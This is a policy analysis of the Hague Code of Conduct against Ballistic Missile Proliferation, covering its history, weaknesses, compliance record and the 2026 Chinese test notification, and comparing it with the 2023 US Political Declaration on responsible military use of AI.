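# The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation as a Precedent for Military AI

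## What does the Hague Code of Conduct ask of states, and why is it not a treaty?

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (the Code, or HCoC) is a voluntary agreement about ballistic missiles and the rockets that launch satellites. It took effect in The Hague on 25 November 2002, and 145 states now belong to it. They promise to show restraint in building and spreading missiles, to outline their missile and space-launch policy each year, and to give advance notice of their launches.

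The Hague Code is relevant to military AI because governments there face a similar choice between waiting for a treaty and making promises now. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, described the global talks on military AI as deadlocked and looked to information exchanges and similar practices instead. The United States had already chosen a voluntary approach in 2023 with its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

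### Rockets and promises

A ballistic missile carries its own fuel and oxidiser, burns them early in the flight, and leaves its payload to coast to a target on earth. A space launch vehicle works the same way but puts its payload into orbit. Smith pointed out in *On Thin Ice*, while diplomats were still negotiating the Code, that most of the technology is interchangeable. A government can therefore develop a missile under cover of a space programme.

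Observers can also mistake a civilian rocket for a ballistic missile. During Boris Yeltsin's presidency, Russian forces went on alert and aides readied the president's nuclear briefcase in response to a Norwegian research rocket. The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique (2023), a French institute that runs the European Union's support programme for the Code, cites the episode as the reason states need to tell each other about launches.

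Such mistakes are dangerous because a long-range missile arrives in minutes, while a bomber takes hours. Smith added that most long-range missiles were too inaccurate, and carried too little, to be worth arming with conventional explosives, so governments tended to think of them together with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. That was truer in 2002 than it is now. Maitre and Héau (2020) noted in *The HCoC* that states increasingly rely on ballistic missiles as conventional weapons of deterrence.

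The Code is what diplomats call soft law, meaning written international commitments that guide conduct without being legally binding. States make its promises publicly to one another, and these are politically binding. A state that breaks them may lose reputation and goodwill, but it does not violate a treaty. Most of the Code's practical content consists of confidence-building measures, which are exchanges of information or agreed practices meant to stop states from misreading each other's military activity. Such measures predate the Code. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every strategic ballistic missile launch, an arrangement that Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) still treats as a model of risk reduction under extreme political tension.

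### What subscribing states promise

The full text, reproduced in the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Key documents about the HCoC*, has a preamble and five numbered paragraphs. It opens with principles, nearly all phrased as a "recognition". Subscribing states recognise the need "comprehensively to prevent and curb" the spread of ballistic missiles able to deliver weapons of mass destruction. They also recognise that participation is voluntary and open to all, that every state may enjoy the peaceful benefits of space, and that no state should use a space programme to hide a missile programme. These principles are thin, but Ahlström's *Non-proliferation of ballistic missiles*, an assessment for the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found no earlier multilateral instrument that explicitly recognised the need to curb these missiles.

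Under the Code's five "general measures", states undertake, among other things, to abide by three space treaties (1967, 1972 and 1975) and to work against missile proliferation globally and regionally. They also undertake to exercise "maximum possible restraint in the development, testing and deployment" of missiles able to carry weapons of mass destruction and, "where possible", to reduce the number they hold.

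No clause in the Code explains how much restraint is possible. At the launching conference, Bolton, then US under secretary of state for arms control, said that Washington did not read the call for restraint as limiting its right to do what its national security required (Bolton 2002, *International Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*). Any other missile power could say the same without contradicting the Code's wording.

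Under the remaining general measures, states are to be vigilant when they assist a foreign space launch programme, and they are not to assist any missile programme in a country that might be developing weapons of mass destruction "in contravention of" its treaty obligations or of treaty norms. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so on Ahlström's reading the clause seems to permit help to their missile programmes. He attributed the odd wording to a wish to let those three states subscribe to the Code.

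Other measures require states to submit information. In an annual declaration, each state outlines its policy on ballistic missiles and gives the number and generic class of those it launched in the preceding year. It does the same for expendable space launch vehicles and includes their launch sites. The Code mentions "relevant information" on missile systems and test sites only as an example of openness, and each government decides what is relevant. According to the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Welcome Package for Outreach Events 2023-2025* (2024), a state without missiles submits only one standard form a year, and membership is free.

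The pre-launch notification covers both missiles and space launch vehicles, test flights included, and should contain four items:

- the generic class of the vehicle, such as an intercontinental or a submarine-launched missile
- the planned time window for the launch
- the launch area
- the planned direction of flight

A notice of this kind leaves out the missile's impact area, which the 1988 US-Soviet agreement requires. Bolton also reserved the right of the United States to launch without notice in wartime.

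States also agree to "consider, on a voluntary basis" inviting international observers to their launch sites, and each host may decide how much access to allow. This clause appears only in the provisions on space launch vehicles, and the Code has no equivalent for military test ranges.

Under the Code's last paragraph, subscribing states meet regularly, in practice once a year in Vienna, and take every decision, including amendments to the Code, by consensus of those present. One state serves as "immediate central contact", a role Austria has held since 2002. A government joins by sending a diplomatic note to the Austrian foreign ministry, as Peitl explained on the ministry's behalf in *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2016). The ministry also runs the online platform, open only to subscribing states, for exchanging declarations and notices. The chair rotates,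 most recently to Jordan, according to Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Jordan takes the Chairmanship of the Code* (2026).

### What the text leaves out

The Code has no inspection system and no penalty for a breach, according to *Hague Code of Conduct (HCOC)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The closest provision lets members set up a mechanism for the "voluntary resolution of questions" about each other's declarations and programmes.

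The code also sets no deadline for launch notices. Members encourage one another to send them as early as possible, according to the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), but a state that gives notice only an hour before launch still complies with the code's wording.

The Code also lacks a firm definition of the missiles it covers, although the drafters could have taken one from existing export rules, which used a range of 300 kilometres and a payload of 500 kilograms. Ahlström reports that adopting those figures was not politically feasible, and that the drafters feared long technical arguments and worried that a detailed definition would become "a trap for the innocent and a signpost to the guilty". As a result, it is unclear whether research rockets like the Norwegian one fall under the Code. Richard Speier, a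 former US defence official, told Kerr that the agreement was defective and predicted that states would look for the weakest set of rules (*Code of Conduct Aims to Stop Ballistic Missile Proliferation*).

The Code does not cover cruise missiles, which fly within the atmosphere like small unmanned aircraft and can also deliver weapons of mass destruction. Armies use them regularly on the battlefield, and Maitre and Héau explain that many states would have refused to share information about where they deploy or test them. Participants at a workshop held by VCDNP, a Vienna disarmament centre, were still discussing cruise missiles and drones as weapons outside the Code (*Workshop Highlights the Evolving Role of HCoC for Global Security*, 2026).

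### From export controls to The Hague

Before 2002 the main instrument against the spread of missiles was the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of states that has coordinated limits on exports of missile technology since 1987. Van Diepen (2022), in *Origins and Development of the Hague Code of Conduct*, credits the regime with helping to end Argentina's Condor missile programme in 1990 and with stalling Libya's.

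By the mid-1990s, however, the remaining buyers were finding ways round it. North Korea copied Soviet-built Scud missiles that Egypt had supplied, then sold the means of producing them to Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and Syria. China, also outside the regime, revived a stagnant Pakistani programme. These sellers had never agreed to limit their exports. Export limits also did nothing to reduce demand, and Smith observed that to many developing countries they looked like the work of a cartel protecting its own advantage.

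After North Korea fired a Taepo Dong-1 rocket over Japan in August 1998, the search for further measures became urgent. Bolder ideas had already failed. Officials under the first President Bush had studied a worldwide version of the 1987 treaty by which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles, but rejected it because they doubted it could be negotiated or verified. A Canadian proposal to ban medium-range missiles globally had found no support among the regime's other members by 1995. In June 1999 Russia proposed a "Global Control System", but the response was lukewarm. Britain suggested a politically binding code of conduct, and around the middle of that year the United States stopped opposing such schemes and began working with the Europeans on a single text.

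Members of the regime took up the idea at Noordwijk in the Netherlands in October 1999, agreed a first draft in Helsinki a year later and finished their version in Ottawa in September 2001. According to Ahlström, they feared that outsiders, many of whom thought the regime discriminatory, would judge the text by who had written it. But no other forum had the technical expertise, and handing the matter to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva, would have ended any hope of a quick result.

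The Code's wording softened during drafting. In October 2000 the Missile Technology Control Regime listed "commitments" and "incentives" among the draft's elements, but by September 2001 it referred to "general measures" and "cooperation". The incentives had been the Code's only material inducement. Under the Helsinki draft, which Disarmament Diplomacy's *Preventing Missile Proliferation* (2001) made public, states could offer them case by case to members that permanently gave up missile or space launch programmes.

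France then hosted 86 states in Paris in February 2002. Wagner, in *States Meet to Discuss Ballistic Missile Code of Conduct*, reported that some participants wanted to ban military ballistic missiles, while others thought the draft offered too little reason to join. Ninety-six states attended a second meeting in Madrid in June. Neither meeting was a formal negotiation. By Madrid, the French had deleted the contentious section on cooperation and left only a sentence in the preamble saying that states "may wish to consider" cooperative measures. Smith (2002), in *Stuck on the Launch Pad*, thought this sentence was too insipid to be worth keeping, and noted that the cut made the Code less attractive to the states the meetings were meant to win over. Denmark consulted governments through the autumn and issued the final text. Ninety-three states subscribed in November, but China, India, Iran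 and Pakistan did not.

### What the drafters wanted

Vann Van Diepen, who oversaw missile non-proliferation policy at the US State Department throughout these years, names four aims that the most active drafters had in mind. He is an insider writing twenty years later, and he views the code favorably, but its text supports his account fairly well.

The drafters wanted a Code that every country could carry out. A ban would have driven away the states that rely on missiles for their security, and a text approving of missiles would have encouraged the rest to acquire them. They settled on "maximum possible restraint" for states that had missiles and a promise by every state to curb their spread. For the same reason, the annual declaration covers a state's missile "policies" rather than its programmes. Fiji has no missile programme, but it can have a policy on missiles to report.

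The second aim was to avoid helping or legitimising the missile programmes that worried the drafters. Incentives were a risk because a government might subscribe to the code in order to collect technology, and Van Diepen gives this as the reason they were scaled back. The warnings against using space programmes to disguise missile programmes serve the same aim, as does the clause stating that the confidence-building measures do not "serve as justification for the programmes" to which they apply. Japan was among the states that insisted on this clause. Ahlström doubted its logic, since no general norm treats missiles as unjustified and it is therefore hard to say what the disclaimer withholds.

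The drafters were also determined to protect export controls, which other governments had tried to weaken in negotiations over chemical and biological weapons. Yet many states outside the Missile Technology Control Regime would never have endorsed it by name. The text therefore refers to "appropriate international endeavours" and to "multilateral, bilateral and national endeavours", phrases broad enough to be read as including export controls.

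The drafters' fourth aim was to get a definite result soon, and this did much to determine the Code's legal form. Van Diepen argues that a treaty would have needed formal verification, which is hard to negotiate, and then ratification, which is also hard to obtain. The drafters decided early that there would be no treaty, whatever else happened. At Ottawa they removed any language from the draft that might suggest a legal obligation, which is why the Code contains no statement that it is non-binding.

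They controlled the procedure just as firmly. Changes to the Ottawa draft required consensus, so a single objection could block any change, and the European Union set a deadline of the end of 2002. Ahlström calls the consensus rule "reverse consensus" and the deadline a "guillotine", and says they made the outcome look settled in advance. Egypt, which took part in both meetings, complained that the process was not genuinely multilateral.

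The best evidence that the drafters were right to hurry comes from a UN panel of experts on missiles, which included Iran, India, Pakistan and the United States. The panel reported in July 2002 without agreeing on a single recommendation, while the Code went from first discussion to launch in three years. Maitre and Héau add that states with missiles would have opposed a legally binding text in any case, which suggests that the drafters could not have secured a treaty even with more time.

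In negotiating the Code, states gave up the means of checking declarations, material incentives to join, and coverage of cruise missiles. Mistry and Smith (2005) argue that leaving out incentives and cruise missiles made the talks easier. They attribute the lack of a major treaty banning missiles to the narrow scope of the Code and of the earlier export regime.

At The Hague, Russia and the Czech Republic wanted a legally binding document rather than a political promise. The Dutch foreign minister, Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, conceded that one would be better, but thought "peer pressure" would bring members to comply. Bolton replied to such doubts that the will to comply mattered more than the legal form, and pointed to members of the treaty against biological weapons that he said were violating it.

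Most delegations consoled themselves that the Code was a first step. But adding further rules would need the consent of every member present, and by 2020 Maitre and Héau judged that hopes for such rules had not been fulfilled.

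## How well has the Code worked, and what has the absence of China and others cost it?

Membership is the part of the Code's record that anyone can check. It grew from 93 states in November 2002 to 145 on 11 March 2024, when Qatar joined. No state has joined since, and growth was already slow. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium lists only one other new member after February 2020, São Tomé and Príncipe.

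India's entry in 2016 probably mattered more than any other. India has nuclear weapons, a busy space programme and a missile, the Agni-V, that can reach major Chinese cities. Many of the other states that joined late, such as São Tomé, have no ballistic missiles or space rockets.

Membership varies widely by region. In 2023 every European state belonged, as did 79 per cent of African states, but only three of 15 Middle Eastern states did, according to Brockmann's *Arms control, non-proliferation and use of missiles*. Pacific Forum lists China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria as important absentees. Four of these have nuclear weapons, so the Code covers only five of the world's nine nuclear-armed states.

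More states support the Code at the United Nations than have subscribed to it. Subscribing states have put a resolution backing the Code to the General Assembly eleven times since 2004. Each time, between 158 and 176 states have voted in favour and no more than two against. In the latest vote on record, on 2 December 2024, 172 states voted in favour, 2 voted against and 10 abstained, according to the UN's voting summary. At least 29 of the 172 had not subscribed to the Code, because only 143 subscribers have a vote in the Assembly. The other two, the Holy See and the Cook Islands, do not.

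These votes commit a government to nothing, and Brockmann and Héau (2023), in SIPRI's yearbook, treat them as only a limited sign of political support. They also report that in 2022 the Central African Republic became the first subscribing state to vote against the resolution, joining Iran.

### Do members file what they promise?

Brockmann and Héau point out that the number of states filing annual declarations and launch notices is not public. Outsiders therefore learn about compliance mainly when governments argue about it.

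The most serious known lapse involved the two largest missile powers. In 2000 the United States and Russia had signed plans for a jointly staffed early-warning centre in Moscow and for a broad system of notices before and after launches. The United States had helped write the Code, but for more than seven years it did not send the notices that were the Code's main practical measure. It was waiting for the 2000 plans to take effect, which they never did. Russia began sending notices under the Code in 2004 and suspended them in 2008, citing American non-compliance among other complaints. The United States finally started in June 2010, hoping that Russia would reciprocate.

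Withholding notices in return is about the only sanction members have, and in this case it may have worked, though slowly. It is less clear whether both countries have filed fully since then. The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique wrote in August 2026 that they were meeting their obligations under the Code and their 1988 agreement with each other. A few months earlier, Pacific Forum wrote that neither country's compliance could be assessed from open sources.

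A state reporting in good faith may still leave out the kinds of launches that its neighbours report. Maitre (2023), in *The HCoC and Strategic Risk Reduction*, traced this to the Code's failure to define a ballistic missile. Some members leave out missiles with a range below 500 kilometres, and members also differ on how they treat research rockets. A blank entry can therefore mean that a state launched nothing, that it broke its promise, or that it reads the Code narrowly.

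Newer technology has widened the gap. A hypersonic glider is launched on a ballistic booster and then manoeuvres through the atmosphere. Maitre's later brief, *The HCoC and New Technologies* (2025), points out that members may not count one as ballistic if it glides for most of its flight. The Code's text on space launches refers to "expendable" vehicles, but companies now reuse their rockets. Maitre suggests that interested states could begin by informally agreeing on common reporting practices, because an amendment would need the consent of all 145 members.

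Members at least kept exchanging launch notices through 2022 and 2023, when political conditions were the worst the exchange has faced, and Russia kept attending. In May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, delegates walked out of the annual meeting, which ended a day early because members could not agree whether to mention the war in their public statement. A year later one state, which Brockmann reports was believed to be Russia, blocked even a summary by the chair.

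### Fewer missile states, more kinds of missile

The drafters hoped to slow the spread of ballistic missiles. The number of states possessing them seems to have fallen, from 34 when the Code began to at least 27 by 2022, when Brockmann and Héau counted them. But the number of different types in service rose significantly over the same period.

Neither trend can be attributed to the Code. The number of states fell largely because many armies retired Soviet-era missiles, which were ageing whether or not their owners had subscribed. The rise in types came from a few states with large programmes. Some of the most active, such as China and North Korea, had never promised restraint, so their new missiles are not evidence that the promise failed. Members with large programmes had promised "maximum possible restraint", but the phrase has no agreed meaning, and nobody can say what they would have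 built without the Code.

Cruise missiles, which the Code does not cover, spread much faster than ballistic missiles. Three states had them in 2002 and at least 25 in 2022. Governments had military reasons to want cruise missiles, so this does not show that they chose them because the Code left them out. Brockmann and Héau do not make that link.

Russia's recent conduct is better evidence of the Code's force than these totals. In December 2023 it began firing North Korean ballistic missiles at Ukraine, and Brockmann reports indications that it may also have begun cooperating more closely with Iran and North Korea on missile and space-launch technology in return for weapons. If so, Russia, a subscriber to the Code, has been helping the kind of programme that members undertake not to assist, but the Code gives the other members no way to establish whether it has.

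### Why the absentees stay away

According to Pacific Forum, Chinese officials argue that established missile powers wrote the Code to suit themselves, that it neglects developing countries hoping to launch satellites, and that such rules belong at the United Nations, where every state has a voice. The first complaint has some basis, since the Code came out of the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members have blocked China from joining. The second is weaker because the Code affirms every state's right to the peaceful benefits of space, although the drafters dropped the cooperation that might have given that right practical value.

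Chinese officials also have military reasons for staying out of the Code. China has had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States or Russia and relies on moving its missiles by road to protect them from attack. In their view, routine launch notices could reveal patterns in its testing, and it would be unfair to ask for them before the states with the largest arsenals make cuts. Pacific Forum adds two motives that Beijing does not state publicly. A notice might prompt American intelligence agencies to watch the launch, and a full record would draw attention to how often China tests. In 2021, China tested more ballistic missiles than the rest of the world combined.

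A launch notice gives the launch area and time window in advance, which a foreign navy would want to know if it hoped to place a ship nearby to gather intelligence. Maitre answers worries about secrecy by correctly noting that members need not disclose where they deploy their missiles, but that does not address this concern.

Among the other absentees, Egypt had objected to the way the Code was drafted. Security Council resolutions forbid North Korea's missile tests, so North Korea would be announcing a violation if it gave notice of one. Pakistan already receives notice of most Indian ballistic missile tests under a separate agreement, so it has less practical reason to join. If it joined, it would also get notice of India's space launches and of missiles fired from submerged submarines, but it would have to tell all the Code's members about its own launches.

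Absences from the Code matter most where two rivals have no notification agreement of their own. China and India both have nuclear weapons, and their soldiers fought a deadly clash on their disputed border in 2020, yet neither notifies the other directly of missile tests. India sends its notices to the Code's members, so if China subscribed, each country would receive the other's.

### The Pacific test of July 2026

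On 6 July 2026 a Chinese nuclear submarine fired a strategic missile with a dummy warhead towards the open Pacific. It came down about 300 kilometres east of Tonga, according to Taiwanese sources cited by the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique. The next day Chen Xi, a spokesperson for China's defence ministry, called the launch routine annual training. Chen presented the advance notice to "relevant countries" as evidence of openness (Xinhua's *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026)).

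Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that China had told them about the test beforehand, but still expressed concern about it. The US State Department complained that the notice had come only a few hours ahead and contained too little detail. At the Conference on Disarmament on 11 August, the US representative said that China had not warned all the countries concerned and had given those it did warn at most two hours' notice. CGTN's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster's account of the meeting, reports this charge but no Chinese denial of the two-hour figure.

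On the same day, 41 governments, including the United States, issued a joint statement calling on all countries to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. They named the Code as one way to do so, and the four details they wanted in each notice matched the Code's almost word for word. They also asked for clear warnings to pilots and sailors, including in the areas where missiles are expected to land.

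The Code sets no deadline, so the 24-hour deadline cannot have come from it. It matches the one in the US-Soviet agreement of 1988. The governments were therefore asking China, a non-member, to do something that the Code does not require them to do for one another.

Li Chijiang, China's disarmament ambassador, argued that China was not bound by the Code because the Code was a voluntary political commitment and China had not subscribed to it. He said China had notified the United States and others out of goodwill. According to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026), Li dismissed the US-led statement as "microphone diplomacy" and accused Washington of failing in its own duties on missile notices. The report gives no example of such a failure, though there was one before 2010.

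Li also said that China had conducted only three intercontinental missile tests, the fewest of the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. That figure is hard to reconcile with Pacific Forum's account, in which China fires most of its intercontinental test missiles north or north-east, towards Russia. Li seems to have counted only flights into the Pacific.

One can read the episode as a success for the Code. The Code did not oblige China to give notice, but China did so for the second time in two years. It had reportedly warned the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand before firing an intercontinental missile more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific in September 2024. In May 2026, Pacific Forum still called that notice a one-off, but the description no longer fits after July. Chinese officials now also cite advance notice as a mark of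 responsible conduct, which makes it a little more awkward for them to launch without it.

It is much less clear that the Code caused this. China has long issued hazard warnings to ships and aircraft under international safety rules, and Pacific Forum attributes the 2024 notice mainly to the rarity of the test and to China's fear of an outcry among its neighbours. Li expressly rejected the Code as a standard. China now gives some notice, but it chooses which governments to notify and when.

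Those choices are the evidence for the other reading, that the Code failed where it mattered. Two hours may be enough to tell a radar crew that a missile is a test, provided the message gets through. In 1995, Maitre notes, Norway had notified Russia of the research rocket that set off the alert, but the Russian foreign ministry did not pass the warning on. A day's notice leaves more time for a warning to get through if an office is slow or closed.

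Joining the Code would have changed less than the August statement implied. China would have had to send its notice to every subscribing state, include the Code's four details, and face questions at the annual meeting in Vienna. But it could still have waited until two hours before launch. Membership would therefore have settled the charge that China warned too few countries, but not the charge that it warned them too late.

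Peer pressure also came from fewer states than the Code's 145 members might suggest. All 41 signatories of the statement were subscribing states, but more than a hundred other subscribers did not sign. Neither India nor any government in Africa or Latin America signed. Because most signatories were US allies, Li could more easily portray the statement as an American campaign.

### Agreements between two rivals

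Three pairs of nuclear-armed states have launch-notification agreements of their own. Pacific Forum's comparison shows how much more exact they are than the Code.

| Agreement | Minimum notice | Launches covered | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, 1988 | 24 hours | Intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | Shorter-range missiles |
| India–Pakistan, 2005 | 72 hours before a five-day launch window | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | Launches from submerged submarines; cruise missiles |
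| Russia–China, 2009 | 24 hours | Ballistic missiles with a range above 2,000 km fired in set directions; space launch vehicles | Each side may now leave two launches a year unannounced |
| The Code, 2002 | None | Ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles | No firm definition of either |

The oldest, the 1988 agreement, has outlasted nearly all the arms control treaties between the United States and Russia. Russia stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, in February 2023, but says it has kept sending notices under the 1988 agreement. In November 2024 it warned Washington before firing its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, even though the launch was an attack and not a test. New START expired in February 2026, and neither side has since accused the other of withholding notices.

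India and Pakistan have a patchier record, and officials on each side complain of launches that the other should have announced. Their agreement also keeps test flights at least 40 kilometres from the border and impact points at least 75 kilometres from it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles. India did not use its hotlines, and acknowledged the accident 48 hours later at a press conference.

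Pacific Forum concludes from these cases that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states last best, while broad and intrusive schemes tend to fail. Its main example of failure is two US-Russian plans from 2000, including the Moscow centre. Both failed because of missile defence, distrust, and disputes over funding, liability and tax. The study also considers the Code a disappointment because it has not become a reliable global tool.

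The comparison is fair on precision but otherwise a little harsh on the Code. Pairs of rivals sign such agreements when each already worries about the other's missiles, so the agreements may last more because of that worry than because only two states are involved. Lasting is also a low bar, since the India-Pakistan agreement has lasted despite the missing notices, and the Code's own exchange of notices continued through the war in Ukraine. The evidence of compliance with the US-Russian agreement is largely the absence of complaints. Maitre argues that the Code has the advantage in reach, because one notice goes at once to every member, while a notice under a two-party agreement informs only one government.

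Pacific Forum's argument is persuasive for China, though. Russia wanted a notification agreement with China because Chinese missiles were flying towards its territory, and it obtained one after long pressure. China agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice before a launch and to send another notice afterwards, and in 2020 it agreed to an extension to December 2030, so its objections to giving notice are evidently not absolute. Until 2024 it had little reason to offer the United States similar terms, because it seldom tested eastward. It has now fired two long-range missiles into the Pacific in under two years. In August the 41 governments requested 24 hours' notice, which China already promises Russia.

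## How does the 2023 US declaration on military AI compare with the Code?

Like the Code, the Political Declaration on military AI is voluntary and was launched in The Hague. American officials unveiled it on 16 February 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) stress that it adds no obligations under international law. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, worked on the declaration, and the two wrote their commentary openly to promote it.

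### Twelve principles become ten

Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, counted 12 principles in the February version and 10 in the November version that replaced it. The revision added material on automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too readily, and on using AI to protect civilians. It dropped a provision on decisions about nuclear weapons. It also does not mention exports, whereas the February text, as reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, had states consider how to apply the principles to "their exports of military AI capabilities".

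Kahn did not explain why the nuclear provision was cut, but thought a separate commitment by the nuclear powers could be "an easy win", since the United States, France and Britain already kept people in control of nuclear decisions. In 2024, according to Romansky, talks between the United States and China led to an agreement emphasising human control over nuclear command. China has not endorsed the Declaration, so direct talks achieved more on this point than the Declaration could have.

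The ten measures in the final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* concern how a state runs its armed forces. Senior officials should oversee AI with "high-consequence applications". Personnel should understand a system's limits before they use it or approve its use. Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and the military should test it for those uses throughout its life. Each system should also have safeguards, such as a way to switch it off if it behaves unexpectedly. Other measures cover legal reviews, unintended bias, and documentation that defence personnel can audit. Steene and Jenks add that the declaration does not require that anyone outside a state's defence establishment be able to do such an audit.

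Much of the declaration was already American policy. Steene and Jenks trace the clause on bias to the Pentagon's own ethical principles, and they cite the review that a Pentagon directive requires for autonomous weapons as an example of senior oversight. The United States was in effect inviting other governments to adopt its own policies, which Kahn thought it should have done years earlier.

Endorsing states also pledge to make their commitment public and to "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures". They promise to keep discussing the subject among themselves, to refine the measures or add new ones, and to promote them to other governments.

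### Endorsements and neglect

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. Kahn counted 49 by January 2024, from all five UN regional groups, and Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) put the number at 54 in March. That figure is more than two years old and may have changed. The endorsers include Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The South China Morning Post called China "notably absent", and The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies* also listed Brazil, India, Israel, Russia and Saudi Arabia as missing in early 2024.

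The State Department hosted the first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024. It drew 161 participants from 60 countries, so at least six countries took part without having endorsed the text. The endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. A sceptic quoted by The Blaze called the group "a hodgepodge of nations" and complained that the countries with the most worrying military AI had stayed away.

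Since January 2025 the Trump administration has shown little interest in this kind of diplomacy. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a rapid shift away from multilateral leadership. It cites the complaint in the administration's AI Action Plan that "too many" international efforts have promoted burdensome regulation. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn wrote in February 2026 that the United States was stepping back, and referred to the Declaration's training and assistance for other militaries as work "previously done". They report no formal withdrawal, so the United States seems to have neglected the Declaration without renouncing it.

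### The two agreements side by side

| | The Code | The Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted by | Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, who then consulted other states | The United States, with allies and partners |
| Legal status | Not legally binding | Not legally binding |
| Scope | Ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles | All military uses of AI |
| What states report | Missile and space-launch policy, the past year's launches, and notice of each new launch | Their commitment, and "appropriate information" on how they carry out the measures |
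| How often | Every year, and before each launch | No interval |
| To whom | Other subscribing states, on a closed platform | The public |
| Central contact | Austria | None in the text |
| Meetings | Yearly in Vienna, under a rotating chair | "Continued discussions", with no schedule |
| Members | 145 | 54 in March 2024 |
| Absent powers | China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and others | China, India, Israel, Russia and others (early 2024) |

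The two agreements are most alike in their origins, since a like-minded group wrote each as a voluntary text and then looked for wider support. The Code's drafters at least consulted outsiders before adopting it, whereas the United States published its principles first and revised them afterwards.

The two differ more on information. Members of the Code are expected to submit a declaration every year, so the others can see when one is missing. The Political Declaration sets no deadline for publishing, and a state that publishes nothing can say it had nothing "appropriate" to release. In January 2024, Kahn still listed finding a way to measure progress as a task for the future.

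The Declaration looks more open than the Code because its endorsers promise to publish information, while outsiders cannot learn how many of the Code's members submit their declarations. But the Declaration sets no common form for what governments publish, so one might release a full testing policy and another only a press release, and both could say they had kept their promise.

The Code and the Declaration also differ in purpose. The Code calls for restraint from its members, while the Declaration opens by stating that military use of AI "can and should be ethical, responsible, and enhance international security". The Declaration sets no limit on what states may build and, without the passage on exports, does not address what they may sell. An American fact sheet that Steene and Jenks quote lists preserving states' ability to "responsibly develop and use AI in the military domain" among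 its goals.

Some of this follows from the Declaration's scope. Steene and Jenks explain that it covers payroll and recruitment software as well as weapons, and a promise of maximum restraint would make little sense for payroll software. Kahn considers this breadth a strength because most diplomacy had dealt only with autonomous weapons, which are a fraction of military uses of AI.

The Declaration is also more demanding than the Code in one way. Careful testing is central to it, whereas a subscribing state can keep every promise in the Code while testing its missiles carelessly. Kahn argues that more reliable systems will malfunction less often, leaving rivals with fewer accidents to mistake for attacks. That benefit doesn't depend on states exchanging documents, but without such exchanges other governments would have little means of knowing that the systems had become more reliable. Kahn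 calls the Declaration the "most comprehensive" multilateral confidence-building measure for military AI, but it is a weak example of one because it involves so little exchange of information.

The lack of a standing arrangement for convening meetings may have hurt the Declaration most. The Code's meetings do not depend on any missile power to convene them. NTI's *Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* lists Argentina, Nigeria and Ireland as chairs in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and Austria handles the paperwork throughout. The Code kept operating even while the United States was withholding its launch notices. The State Department convened the Declaration's first plenary, and the text does not assign any other government to call the next one if the United States loses interest.

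The Code also has the advantage in membership. It includes both of the largest nuclear powers, the United States and Russia, as well as India. Neither Russia nor India had endorsed the Declaration by early 2024.

### Who cites the Code as a model for AI?

Explicit appeals to the Code are rare in writing on military AI. The clearest is in UNIDIR's *Modernizing Arms Control* (2020), a study of AI systems that support military decisions. The study describes codes of conduct as "the bridge between voluntary measures and CBMs" (confidence-building measures) and cites the Hague Code as an example. It briefly summarizes the Code, giving its membership as 135 when 143 states had joined, then turns to AI principles from national agencies and companies such as Google.

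UNIDIR offers that as an illustration and does not propose that states copy the Code for AI. It chose the data exchange under the Biological Weapons Convention as its example of governments sharing information successfully.

Kahn's case for the Declaration relies on other precedents: President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of 1955, the hotline between Washington and Moscow, the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The Helsinki Final Act required advance notice of major troop movements, much as the Code does for launches. Kahn notes that each measure dealt with a narrow part of one problem. This is somewhat at odds with praising a Declaration that covers everything, although Kahn wants narrower agreements to follow it.

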